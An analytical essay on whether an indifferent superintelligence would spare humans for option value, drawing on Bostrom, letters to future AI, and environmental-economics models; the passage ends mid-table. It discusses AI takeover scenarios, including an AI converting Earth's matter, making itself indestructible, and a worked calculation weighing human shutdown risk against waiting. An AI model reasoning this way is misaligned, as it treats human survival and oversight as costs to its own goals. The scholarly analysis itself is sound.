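# Would a superintelligence keep humans because it might need them later? The option value argument

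## The argument and the background it needs

According to the option value argument, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, would keep humans alive even if it did not care about them. Option value is an economics term for the worth of keeping a choice available for later. Proponents argue that extinction is permanent, that the system could not yet know how valuable living things might turn out to be to it, and that a competent planner in that position would therefore preserve them.

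The system in question is indifferent to humans rather than hostile, meaning that its goals give human welfare no weight for its own sake. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Goals, intelligence and the worry about matter

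A final goal is something an agent wants for itself. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post on Bostrom's book, describes it as the agent's raison d'être, which all its other activity serves. An instrumental reason favours something only because it helps with a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of tax returns. People wouldn't normally be said to have a "drive" to fill one out, but most people in modern societies have a reason to, since not doing so causes trouble that interferes with what they do want. If an indifferent system keeps humans alive, its reason has to be instrumental.

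The same paper formalised the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be extremely skilled at these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for some weak constraints. A very unintelligent agent could not have complicated motives, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with there being moral truths, and even with everyone who fully grasps them acting on them, because a system might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. The thesis is about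 which systems are possible, not how likely anyone is to build them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values and therefore calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence already involves values. This is plausible as an account of animals, but a system whose intelligence developed around its own needs would have values about those needs, which need not include human welfare. If high intelligence did reliably bring concern for living things, the option value argument would have no indifferent system to make predictions about.

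Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is staying in existence, since an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around. Another is acquiring matter and energy, which are useful for nearly everything. The standard worry is that human bodies consist of usable matter, and humans occupy land and consume energy that a system could use for other purposes. In an often-repeated line from 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Conversion, in which a system uses the Earth's matter, energy or land for its own purposes in ways that destroy life there, would not require malice. The alternative is sparing, which means leaving living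 humans and their environment in place.

The extent of convergence is disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a "default tendency" for agents with most possible final goals to seek power, at least if they reason well about means. It also reports that the philosopher Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not count power among them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines an informal defence of the convergence thesis and a family of mathematical theorems, and finds that none supports a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a significant existential risk.

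### Three letters to a future AI

Alexey Turchin entered an early version of his letter, *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), for a prize in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He also asked readers of the forum LessWrong to check it for logical mistakes and for the "general sanity of the idea". The fullest version is the revised *Message to Any Future AI* (2021). It is addressed primarily to an unfriendly AI, especially a "Young AI", his term for one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He thinks this stage is the most dangerous because the system understands little, faces rivals and has humans trying to switch it off. He says a full superintelligence could reach all his conclusions without reading them, though perhaps too late.

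He published the letter because he expects any self-improving AI to read what humans have written about AI, and he thinks much of that writing amounts to instructions for taking over the world. He regards the letter as a last line of defence and gives it about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. Whether such letters could influence an AI is a separate question from whether their argument is sound.

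Turchin offers around forty arguments, many of them about simulations and aliens. He uses the one about option value to answer an objection. Much of his case resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous benefit justifies a modest sacrifice now. Critics of such wagers point out that opposite small chances may cancel. Humans might turn out to be useful, for example, but they might also rebel. Turchin replies that sparing humans and killing them are not symmetrical, because a superintelligence that spares humans can still kill them later if a reason appears, but one that kills them cannot undo it and loses, as he counts it, half of the possible variants.

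The "half" is imprecise because counting options does not measure their value. Sparing humans also does not keep every later choice open. Turchin grants that humans may try to turn a young AI off, and he estimates that the AI would lose a billion times more from this than from not using their atoms. Waiting therefore carries an irreversible risk for an AI that humans can still turn off. Turchin answers that the AI can remove this risk by making itself indestructible, which does not require killing anyone, whereas attempting mass killing would increase human resistance.

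He later explains why the system might regret exterminating humanity. As it continues to develop, it may discover new properties of the universe or new game-theoretical solutions for its goals. "The world picture may change and you may need humanity again," he writes. He therefore advises it to postpone all irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself or has built a complete model of the universe, whichever comes first.

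In 2023 James D. Miller of Smith College, Olle Häggström of Chalmers University of Technology, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Alexander F. Miller published a shorter letter, this time addressed directly to a superintelligence. They assume a reader that neither loves nor hates humans, and they hope the letter will also appeal to people and attract talent to sharpen the arguments. The first reason they give for keeping humanity is option value. A superintelligence that keeps humanity may later discover reasons to do so, and one that plans to turn planet-sized masses into computing power should expect to learn far more than it knows now. They concede that it might be able to resurrect humans after killing them, but say this would probably take a lot of resources. They ask whether it is sure that preserving humans would take more resources than killing and then resurrecting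 them. Resurrected humans would also trust it less. If it is determined to kill humans anyway, they ask it to make sure first that it has the technology to bring them back.

Kanad Chakrabarti reworked this letter in April 2025, copying some sections word for word. Chakrabarti (2025) changes the reasons to maintain human existence into reasons to maintain "advanced Earthly biological life", and the thing a system might have to resurrect becomes humanity's whole ecosystem. The opening plea is now for the AI to leave alone the ecological conditions that humans need. Chakrabarti also swaps killing for a broader term, "Replace", which covers killing or enslaving humans, making them suffer materially more than they ordinarily do, and materially altering those ecological conditions. The term does not cover taking control of the accessible universe if humans and their ecosystem are unharmed, so Chakrabarti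 concedes that control to the AI. Chakrabarti wants the text to enter the training data of future systems and to grow through human, and perhaps eventually AI, feedback, but calls the effort probably quixotic.

Chakrabarti's notes to the option value passage cite Turchin by page number. The three letters repeat one argument with small changes, so having three of them doesn't make it stronger. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter told Turchin that an AI should discount arguments from someone with such a clear stake in one answer. Turchin replied that a strong interest can help a person find strong arguments. That may be true, but human readers have the same stake, so they have reason to test each step separately.

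### The six premises

None of the letters lays the argument out in steps. It needs six premises:

1. Living things hold something that the system does not know.
2. This might one day serve the system's goals, whatever those goals are.
3. Destruction is irreversible, and records and samples (data such as genomes, scans and texts; material such as seeds, cells and frozen tissue) are no substitute for living populations.
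4. Human beings are among the living things worth keeping.
5. Sparing costs the system little.
6. The system will learn more later, so it will be better placed to choose then than now.

The conclusion is that an indifferent system would spare humans and the rest of life, at least until it had learned enough to be confident it did not need them.

The letters give little direct support for the first two premises. Turchin notes that every human being holds much unique information, and Chakrabarti suggests that humanity could serve as data on how evolved intelligences behave in groups. But the "might" in the second premise is very weak, because almost anything might prove useful, including the computers that a system could build from the same matter. The opportunity cost of sparing living things is the value of the best other use of that matter, and living things have to offer more than that.

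The letters themselves give reason to doubt the third premise. Turchin ends a section by advising an AI that must kill humanity to do it reversibly, by freezing brains or at least scanning them. He supposes that a system could store human DNA and history for billions of years and revive the species when it had a use for it. He also reprints a Russian-language commenter's reply that a few million DNA samples would be easy to store and that the AI could restart humanity from them whenever it liked. If that is feasible, a system that stored the samples could kill everyone and still keep the option of using humans later. The 2023 paper's point about the resources needed for resurrection is a better defence, but it changes the premise from a claim about irreversibility to one about relative resource use.

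Early critics of the fourth premise mostly objected to the number of humans it would preserve. Vladimir Slepnev, replying to Turchin's prize entry in November 2017, wrote that arguments from humanity's intellectual value support only "preserving a handful of humans as lab rats". A LessWrong reply to the 2023 letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, argues that a few thousand humans would be enough, just as conserving the three-toed sloth does not take a billion sloths. Neither objection refutes the logic of option value, but both reduce what it protects from eight billion people in their own habitat to a small captive population.

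The LessWrong reply also criticizes the 2023 paper for giving no figures for its fifth premise. Turchin does give some. He allows ten tons of material per person for life on a space station and concludes that housing all of humanity would take less than one part in a hundred billion of the easily available matter in the solar system. Preserving the planet as well would, by his own account, require the greatest sacrifice from a system in its early stages, and a system in a hurry to surround the sun with energy collectors might not accept that. Turchin also argues that the value of preserving humans has to exceed the value of their atoms and habitat plus the value of permanently removing the risk they pose, at every moment of the system's existence.

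The sixth premise gives a reason to wait, but only for a limited time. Turchin advises waiting until the system has a complete model of the universe. After that, the advice no longer protects humans unless the model includes a use for them.

The option value argument concerns what an indifferent system would do, not whether it ought to spare humans or whether they deserve it. Bostrom makes the same distinction. A system could fail every moral standard and still be powerful enough to reshape the world, so predicting its behaviour requires looking at its goals and its skill in pursuing them. Option value also appears in a moral argument. Chakrabarti's earlier essay *Unpicking Extinction* (2023) reports Bostrom's view that humans should avoid extinction partly to preserve option value, since so many questions about what people want, individually and as a species, remain open, and irreversible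 changes should wait until we are wiser. That reasoning appeals to people who care how those questions are answered, but an indifferent system would keep humans only if they were useful to its own goals.

The letters contain pleas and advice. Even if the advice is good, predicting that an AI would follow it requires a convergence claim, like the one behind the fear of conversion. Turchin explicitly describes benevolence as a possible convergent sub-goal for most advanced AIs. Doubts like Thorstad's about power-seeking therefore apply here too. Nearly every system may have some instrumental reason to keep humans, just as nearly every system may have some reason to take their land. To predict that humans would be spared, proponents have to show that the first reason outweighs the second for most of the goals an indifferent system might have.

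## How option value is calculated

Since the 1960s, economists have weighed preserving something against converting it, mostly for wild land that a government could leave alone or build on. They have an exact rule for when a possible future use justifies postponing an irreversible change. The rule can favour waiting even when the future use is very unlikely, but only under conditions that an AI system might not meet.

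### Two meanings of option value

The idea goes back to Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*. He imagined a private park like Sequoia National Park, whose giant trees nobody could replace. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still loses money, so by ordinary accounting the park should close. Weisbrod objected that some people who have never visited, and may never visit, would pay to keep the option open, but the owner has no way to charge them.

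*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) lists four conditions under which this kind of demand matters. People are unsure whether they will want the good, they can't buy it now and store it, it has no close substitutes, and restarting supply after a stop is extremely expensive. These conditions carry over easily to an AI. A system that could store whatever was useful about humans, or find a substitute for it, would gain little from keeping them alive.

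Economists argued for years over whether option value was a new idea. One critic, Long, called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", which is the benefit buyers get beyond the price they pay. Lindsay defended Weisbrod by comparing option value to an insurance premium. In this view, option value comes from risk aversion, since a cautious person may pay more than the expected benefit to remove the uncertainty. But she may pay less if she would only want to visit the park in years when she is already well off, because the option would then benefit her when she needs it least. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reports that economists generally agree this kind of option value can be positive or negative.

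A calculation of option value that assumes risk aversion doesn't help much in predicting what an indifferent system would do, because indifference to humans doesn't imply a dislike of risk. A paperclip maximiser that valued every paperclip equally would have no preference between a certain million paperclips and an even chance of two million or none.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) identified a different value that requires no risk aversion. It considered wild land that development would permanently destroy, while people were still learning what the land was worth. Someone who leaves the land alone can decide later, with better information, whether to develop it. Quasi-option value is the extra value that this ability to decide later gives to avoiding the irreversible act. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called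 it the irreversibility effect.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) applies the idea to tropical rainforest. The prospect of better research is itself a reason to conserve more forest now, even though the research may show that forests are worth less than people currently believe. Loggers can still cut the forest down if that happens, but conserving it now means it will still be standing if the research shows it is worth more.

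### The two-period model

The usual formal version follows the economist Michael Hanemann. In Fisher and Hanemann's model (*Option Value*, 1989), a planner decides in the first period whether to develop a tract of wild land. If the planner leaves it wild, they face the same choice in the second period, but if they develop it, it stays developed.

Write 0 for wild land and 1 for developed land. The planner knows the first-period benefits, B₁(0) and B₁(1). The second-period benefits, B₂, also depend on an unknown quantity θ, such as the value of a species living on the tract. E[ ] stands for an average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The planner's prospects are then:

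- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Wait and learn nothing: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}
- Wait and learn θ: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The last two lines differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. A planner who learns nothing averages over the possible values of θ and then makes one choice for all of them, while a planner who learns θ makes the best choice for each value, and the third line averages the results. Quasi-option value is the third line minus the second. It cannot be negative, because choosing separately for each value is never worse on average than making one choice for all of them. This holds whether or not the planner dislikes risk.

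Now suppose an indifferent system replaces the planner, and value is measured by contribution to the system's final goal. In this example, which uses invented numbers, converting the Earth yields 1, whether the system does it now or later, and waiting reduces the value by 0.01. The living Earth turns out to be worth 10 to the system with probability p, and 0 otherwise.

If the system can never learn which is true, sparing the Earth permanently is worth 10p on average. That beats conversion only if p is above 10%, or above 10.1% after counting the value lost by waiting.

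If the system will learn the truth before choosing again, it can keep the Earth in the good case and convert it in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 10p + (1 − p) − 0.01, or 0.99 + 9p. This is more than 1 when 9p is above 0.01, which means p must be above about 0.11%, roughly a ninetieth of the probability required without learning.

| Probability p | Convert now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait, learn the truth | Quasi-option value |
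|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9945 | 0.0045 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | 4.99 | 5.49 | 0.50 |

At p = 1%, waiting is worth 1.08, compared with 1 for converting now. If the system learned nothing while waiting, waiting would be worth 0.99, because the system would lose 0.01 to the delay and then convert anyway. The quasi-option value is the difference between 1.08 and 0.99, or 0.09. It is largest at p = 10%, where the average value of the living Earth equals that of conversion and new information is most useful. At p = 50%, the system would spare the Earth even if it expected to learn nothing.

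In the first row, the quasi-option value is positive, but converting now is still the better choice. The economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed Arrow and Fisher's conclusion in 1984 that quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) reply in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had mistaken it for the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". So the fact that extinction is permanent is not enough to show that a system would avoid causing it.

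Arrow and Fisher thought of quasi-option value as a tax on development that corrects for ignoring future learning. At p = 1%, a system that ignored learning would value waiting at 0.99 and converting at 1, so it would convert. A tax of 0.09 would reduce the value of converting to 0.91, and the system would wait. Waiting would then be better by 0.08, which equals its true advantage when learning is taken into account.

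That 0.08 is also the ordinary value of information, which is how much the expected result of the whole decision improves if the system can learn something first. The quasi-option value is 0.09 because it measures what learning adds for a system that has already decided to wait. Fisher and Hanemann prove that the quasi-option value is never smaller than the ordinary value of information.

### How much the living Earth would have to be worth

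If the living Earth might be worth V instead of 10, waiting is worthwhile when p(V − 1) is larger than the value lost by waiting, so V has to be greater than 1. If the living Earth could be worth at most 0.9, no probability would justify waiting, even if the Earth were very useful to the system and there were a great deal to learn about it. If it could be worth 2, p would have to be above 1%.

Very large values of V cause the opposite problem. If the living Earth might be worth a million times as much as conversion, a probability of one in a hundred million is enough to justify preserving it. The answer then depends almost entirely on how the system handles tiny chances of enormous benefits, which is the difficulty with Pascal's wager that Turchin was trying to avoid.

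The model does help answer one objection, that the computers a system could build from the Earth might also turn out to have unexpected uses. Reiling and Anderson similarly ask whether the output of dams and other development projects has an option value too. It may well have one, but a system that waits keeps both options, because it can still build the computers later. This reply works as long as conversion remains possible and is worth about as much later as it is now.

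Fisher and Hanemann illustrate how much difference that makes with a wild perennial relative of corn found in a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, estimated that a successful perennial hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and preparation costs, though they called the number highly conjectural.

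In their partly hypothetical calculation, Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation of the plant's habitat a 25% chance of producing any benefit, and development a 90% chance. The largest possible benefit of each was around $7 billion. The average future benefit was $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop immediately only if the present benefits of doing so exceeded those of preservation by more than that. Development's higher average future benefit is not a reason to develop now, because the planner can still get it by developing later.

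### Why free information never hurts

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem about the value of learning in general. He proved that a coherent agent in L. J. Savage's decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

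Suppose an agent has to choose among several acts and can run a free test first. Whatever the test shows, the agent can still choose A, the act that looks best now. It switches only if the result makes another act look better, in which case it expects to gain, and otherwise it does A and loses nothing. Averaged over all possible results, testing first is therefore at least as good as doing A immediately, and strictly better if there is some chance that the result will make another act look better. The same inequality makes quasi-option value non-negative.

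The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The test is free, and the time it takes costs nothing either.
- All the acts are still available afterwards.
- Running the test does not itself change how well the acts would turn out.
- The agent maximises expected utility, both now and after the test, with the same goals.
- The agent updates by conditionalization, so its new probability for a claim is the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that the evidence was true.

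Graves (1989) relaxes the last assumption in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. He proves the same result for agents who learn nothing for certain, as when someone glimpses a colour in poor light, provided they update by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed. The other assumptions are harder to drop. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. An AI that ran tests on human beings could easily violate the third assumption. If people noticed the tests and began to prepare against the AI, it might end up worse off than if it had acted at once.

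Irreversibility matters because of the second assumption. A system that destroyed the living Earth and later learned that it had been worth 10 could not use the information. By Good's theorem, the system has a reason to find out what living things are worth to it. Quasi-option value is what it would lose by converting the Earth before finding out.

### What waiting requires

The system has to be able to learn without converting the Earth. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 note calls this independent learning, and contrasts it with cases where only development produces the information. For example, if nobody knows whether there is oil under the seabed off California, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out. Having to develop in order to learn strengthens the case for some development. How much development depends on how quickly the information comes, since a few wells may be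 enough.

Uncertainty about what living things are worth usually favours preserving them, because biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing the land where it grows. The perennial corn was found in a deliberate search, and clearing its habitat first would have destroyed it. A system could likewise study living things while leaving them in place.

But it might also be unsure what conversion would yield, and it might need to convert something to find out. A small trial, perhaps on the Moon, could settle that. The problem is harder if the system could learn faster with more computing power and could get that power by converting part of the Earth. It would then have to decide how much to convert, but the model only covers converting everything or nothing. Hanemann's *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (1989) warns that some of the standard conclusions need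 modifying when the level of development can vary continuously.

What the system learns must also be able to change its choice. Graham-Tomasi shows that quasi-option value is zero if the planner would make the same decision whatever the news. Even a test that is usually right can fail this requirement. Suppose p is again 1%, and the system's only test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the Earth is valuable. Out of 1,000 such planets, 10 would be valuable, and the test would correctly pick out 9 of them. It would also wrongly pick out 99 of the 990 worthless ones. A positive result would therefore mean only a 9 in 108 chance, or about 8.3%, that the Earth was valuable. Since sparing the Earth requires a chance above 10%, the system would convert it even after a positive result. It would have lost 0.01 by waiting for a test that could not affect its decision.

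With a test that is right 95% of the time, a positive result raises the probability to about 16%, which is enough to change the decision. Waiting is then worth about 1.03, compared with 1.08 for learning the truth. Several weaker tests could have the same effect if their errors were independent. Proponents therefore need to show that a superintelligence would learn enough about the value of living things to overturn a strong initial presumption that they are not worth keeping, not just that it would keep learning.

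Finally, whoever makes the later choice has to be willing and able to act on the result. Good's agent keeps the same goals throughout, but an AI that redesigns itself might not, or it might hand the decision to a successor with different goals. It might also have committed to a conversion date it cannot change. In any of these cases, the information could arrive on time and still not change the decision.

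The example can include this risk. Let q be the probability that the system learns the truth in time and then acts on it. When p is below 10%, waiting is worth 0.99 + 9pq, so waiting is better only if p multiplied by q is above about 0.11%. A q of 12% is enough at p = 1%, but at p = 0.2%, q has to be above about 56%. With these invented numbers, the requirement is fairly easy to meet at p = 1% but quickly gets harder as the initial probability falls.

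Even when all these conditions hold, the calculation supports waiting but not sparing humans permanently. At p = 1%, a system that waits and learns the truth still converts the Earth in 99 cases out of 100. The example also leaves out records and samples, which would reduce the loss from converting now.

### When delay is irreversible too

Graham-Tomasi finds that, in a more general model than Arrow and Fisher's, the prospect of learning can favour either keeping things as they are or changing them irreversibly. Suppose a patient knows that one of two medicines will cure her, but not which. If she will never find out, she has to save enough to buy both. If she expects to find out before she needs them, she can save enough for one and spend the rest today. The prospect of learning has led her to spend more now, and she can't undo that spending. Similarly, a system storing fuel to keep ecosystems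 alive might store less and burn more now if it expected to learn which ecosystems it needed.

A 1980 theorem by the economist Larry Epstein, which Graham-Tomasi adapts to natural resources, gives a condition that rules out such cases. Better information leads to more preservation if the value of preserving one more unit is a convex function of the planner's beliefs. Convexity means that if information could move the planner's beliefs in different directions, the unit is worth at least as much on average as it would be if those beliefs stayed at their average. The all-or-nothing choice between sparing and converting has this property, but more complicated choices may not.

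Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that benefits can be lost permanently, but so can the money spent on protecting them if it goes into equipment with no other use. Uncertainty can therefore give a government considering pollution controls a reason to act early, before the damage becomes permanent, and also a reason to delay buying equipment it may not need.

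The mathematics does not inherently favour nature. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed a firm deciding whether to build a factory whose cost it could never recover. If the firm waits, it will learn whether the price of its product has gone up or down. Fisher shows that their model and the wild-land model are formally equivalent. In both, the option to postpone has value because the decision-maker will learn something by waiting and will still be free to use it. If waiting were irreversible and the system could undo conversion, the same formula would favour conversion.

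The example can also include the risk that humans switch the system off while it waits. Let r be the probability of this. Suppose that the system would lose everything if switched off, and that converting now would remove the risk. Waiting is then worth (1 − r)(1 + 9p) − 0.01. At p = 1%, waiting is better only if r is below about 7.3%. At p = 0.2%, r has to be below about 0.8%.

If converting now also risks shutdown, as Turchin's point about human resistance implies, that risk has to be compared with the risk of shutdown from waiting. A system that nobody could stop would face little risk of shutdown while it waited, so option value protects humans least from Turchin's young AI, which could still be stopped.

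## What living things hold that a superintelligence might not know

In the worked example, the case for waiting depended on p, the probability that the living Earth would turn out to be worth more to the system than a converted one. To argue that p is more than negligible, proponents have to name something in living things that a superintelligence would not already know and that might matter to a system whose goals are nothing like ours. Biology offers many candidates. Economists have tried to estimate the value of such unknowns, and most of their estimates are low, for a reason that also applies to an AI.

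### What biologists do not know

Biologists have never examined most species. Maier (2012), in *Theories of Biodiversity Value*, put the number of documented species at about 1.5 million and the true total at 10 million or perhaps many more. Scientists had studied few of the documented ones in any depth. His figures are more than a decade old, but collecting since then could not have closed so wide a gap.

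Biologists can't explain an organism from its genome sequence alone. Only 1 to 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Part of the rest controls when and where cells switch genes on, and most of the variants linked to common diseases lie outside the coding regions. Nobody knows what most of the small differences between two people's genomes do, or whether they do anything.

Ten million species could form about 50 trillion pairs. Most of those pairs never meet, but ecologists have examined only a tiny share of the ones that do, and the effect of one species on another can depend on a third. Parasitic species may outnumber free-living ones by four to one, according to an estimate that Maier cites, so biologists can't understand many species without studying their hosts.

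Brains are even harder to understand. In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in a small worm, *C. elegans*, but they still can't fully predict the worm's behaviour from it. For human brains, there is also no generally accepted theory of why their activity comes with conscious experience at all.

A more intelligent system could settle some of this by analyzing existing data more carefully. But the genome of a beetle that nobody has collected depends on chance mutations, so the system couldn't deduce it from physics and would have to examine the beetle. Still, an arbitrary goal is more likely to benefit from general principles, such as how proteins fold, than from the accidents of one beetle's ancestry. A system could probably learn those principles from a modest sample of living things, which is a problem for the option value argument. The best exceptions are accidents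 that produced a good design, such as an unusually efficient enzyme.

### What machines can already read

Evo 2, released in 2025, is a language model for DNA. It treats a genome as text in a four-letter alphabet and learns to predict each letter from the ones before it. Researchers judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a sequence with and without the change. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) applies this method to stretches of a million letters. If the model has learned that an element matters, damaging it should lower the average probability more than a comparable random change does.

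A DNA language model doesn't have to be told what any gene is for. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) says that one such model, Evo 2, is strong at predicting the effects of mutations, including those in BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. It adds that Evo 2 can design long synthetic sequences that resemble natural genomes.

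AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, predicts laboratory measurements instead of the next letter of DNA. It takes a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of properties, some of them letter by letter, including how active each gene is, where proteins attach to the DNA, and how the cell cuts and joins the RNA copied from it (splicing) (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). Geneticists already use it to choose among candidate variants. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* narrowed the search for causes of a spinal disease to five high-priority variants, then ran AlphaGenome on both versions of each to see which predicted measurements changed.

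These models still miss a good deal. *AlphaGenome: a framework for integrated regulatory variant interpretation* reports that its model captures the core features of splicing but still has difficulty with tissue-specific effects in some contexts. Protein models have trouble with insertions and deletions, which add or remove parts of a protein. On a standard test of these, *Towards A Generative Protein Evolution Machine with DPLM-Evo* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.495 for its own model and 0.530 for the best model it lists. A score of 1 would mean that the model ranked the mutations in the same order as experiments did, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

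The results are weaker for whole cells. *EVA* (2026), a paper on modelling the immune system, cites a 2025 comparison in which Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders found that deep learning did not yet predict the effects of altering genes better than simple linear formulas did.

A DNA model may score mutations well because it has learned which sequences evolution tends to keep, without having learned how DNA works. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) tries to distinguish these kinds of learning by testing models on DNA that evolution would be unlikely to produce.

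The limits of these models are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would fail to predict, because the models are narrow and the field is moving quickly. More money would remove some of those limits. Scoring a million letters with a smaller version of Evo 2 took sixteen high-end processors, which most genetics laboratories can't spare but a superintelligence presumably could.

The models learn from the DNA and protein that living things carry. The two best scores on the insertion and deletion test came from methods that analyze groups of related natural proteins together, though another method of that kind did worse than every single-sequence model on the list, so analyzing related proteins together doesn't always help. Natural variety is therefore useful data for a system studying biology. The system would have a reason to read genomes before destroying the organisms, but a much weaker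 reason to keep the organisms afterwards.

### What one more species is worth

The economist Martin Weitzman tried to measure diversity, which he defined as collective dissimilarity. It depends on how much the members of a group differ from one another. He remarked in *What to Preserve* that people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often really mean that the bird is beautiful or majestic.

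Suppose two beetle species differ from each other by 1 unit, and a squid species differs from both by 5. One way to measure their diversity is to count the species one at a time, adding each one's distance from the nearest species already counted. The total is 6. Losing the squid reduces the total by 5, while losing one beetle reduces it by only 1, because the other beetle has most of the same features. But if one beetle is already gone, losing the second reduces the total by 5.

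In Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, the measure became part of a rule for spending a limited budget. Noah cannot fit every species on the ark, so he ranks them by

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinctive the species is, and U is its direct usefulness apart from that. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) gives the cuteness of pandas and the practical value of goats as examples of U. ΔP is how much a place on the ark raises the species' chance of survival, and C is what the place costs. The ranking is the same for any size of ark, though the rule is an approximation. If saving the squid (D = 5) costs 2 and raises its chance of survival by 10 percentage points, it scores 0.25. A beetle with D = 1 that costs 1 and gains 50 points scores 0.5, so it gets a place before the squid.

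An indifferent system might set U at zero for nearly everything, and the argument would then depend on D. *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation* explains why conservationists care about a similar quantity, the evolutionary distance covered by a set of species. This distance indicates how many different features the set contains, including undiscovered ones. For an AI, then, D would measure the chance of finding something new. But the formula assumes that Noah has already decided to build an ark and only needs to choose which species to take. A system that gains nothing from variety has no reason to build one.

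To find out what undiscovered features are worth, economists turned to drug discovery, where firms do search wild species for useful chemicals. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper limit on the value of the marginal species, meaning one more species added to all the others. They imagined a firm that tests species one after another until it finds the drug it wants. An extra species matters only if every other species fails, so its value to one search is

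v = (pR − c)(1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the chance that any given species succeeds, R is the revenue from a success, c is the cost of a test and N is the number of other species. (p and R have different meanings in the earlier formulas.) The first bracket is the expected profit from testing the species, and the second factor is the probability that the firm will ever need to test it.

With their figures of $450 million for R, $3,600 for c and 250,000 plant species, a species is worthless if p is 1 in 125,000, because the expected revenue only just covers the test. If p is 1 in 10,000, a species is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, because the firm would almost certainly have found its drug elsewhere. The value peaks at about $90 per search, when p is near 1 in 83,000. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* argues that if useful species are common, they are redundant, and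 if they are so rare that none duplicates another, any given species is very unlikely to be useful.

If there are about ten searches a year, forever, the $90 becomes roughly $9,400 per species. An extra hectare of forest in western Ecuador, the richest area in the study, protects about 0.002 of an additional species, so it is worth about $21.

Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000 with *Valuing Bioprospecting Leads*, which valued the same hectare at $9,177. They objected that Simpson and his co-authors had assumed firms sample species blindly, when real researchers know something about where to look. Researchers test the most promising places first, and those places are valuable because a discovery there may save the cost of testing the rest.

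Costello and Ward (2006), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, showed that this was not what separated the two estimates. They ran Rausser and Small's model with the search in random order, and the hectare was still worth $8,836. In the worst possible order, it was worth $8,455. About 93% of a place's value came from the chance that it would succeed where everything else had failed, and that chance doesn't depend on the order of the search. Nearly all of the gap came from different inputs, most of which neither side had defended:

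| Change from the 1996 study to the 2000 study | Value per hectare multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 39,605 species in the search instead of 250,000 | 12.5 |
| Species increase in proportion to land area | 4 |
| 26.43 searches a year instead of 10.52 | 2.5 |
| $914 to test a species instead of $3,600 | 2.5 |
| A coding error in the discounting | 1.1 |
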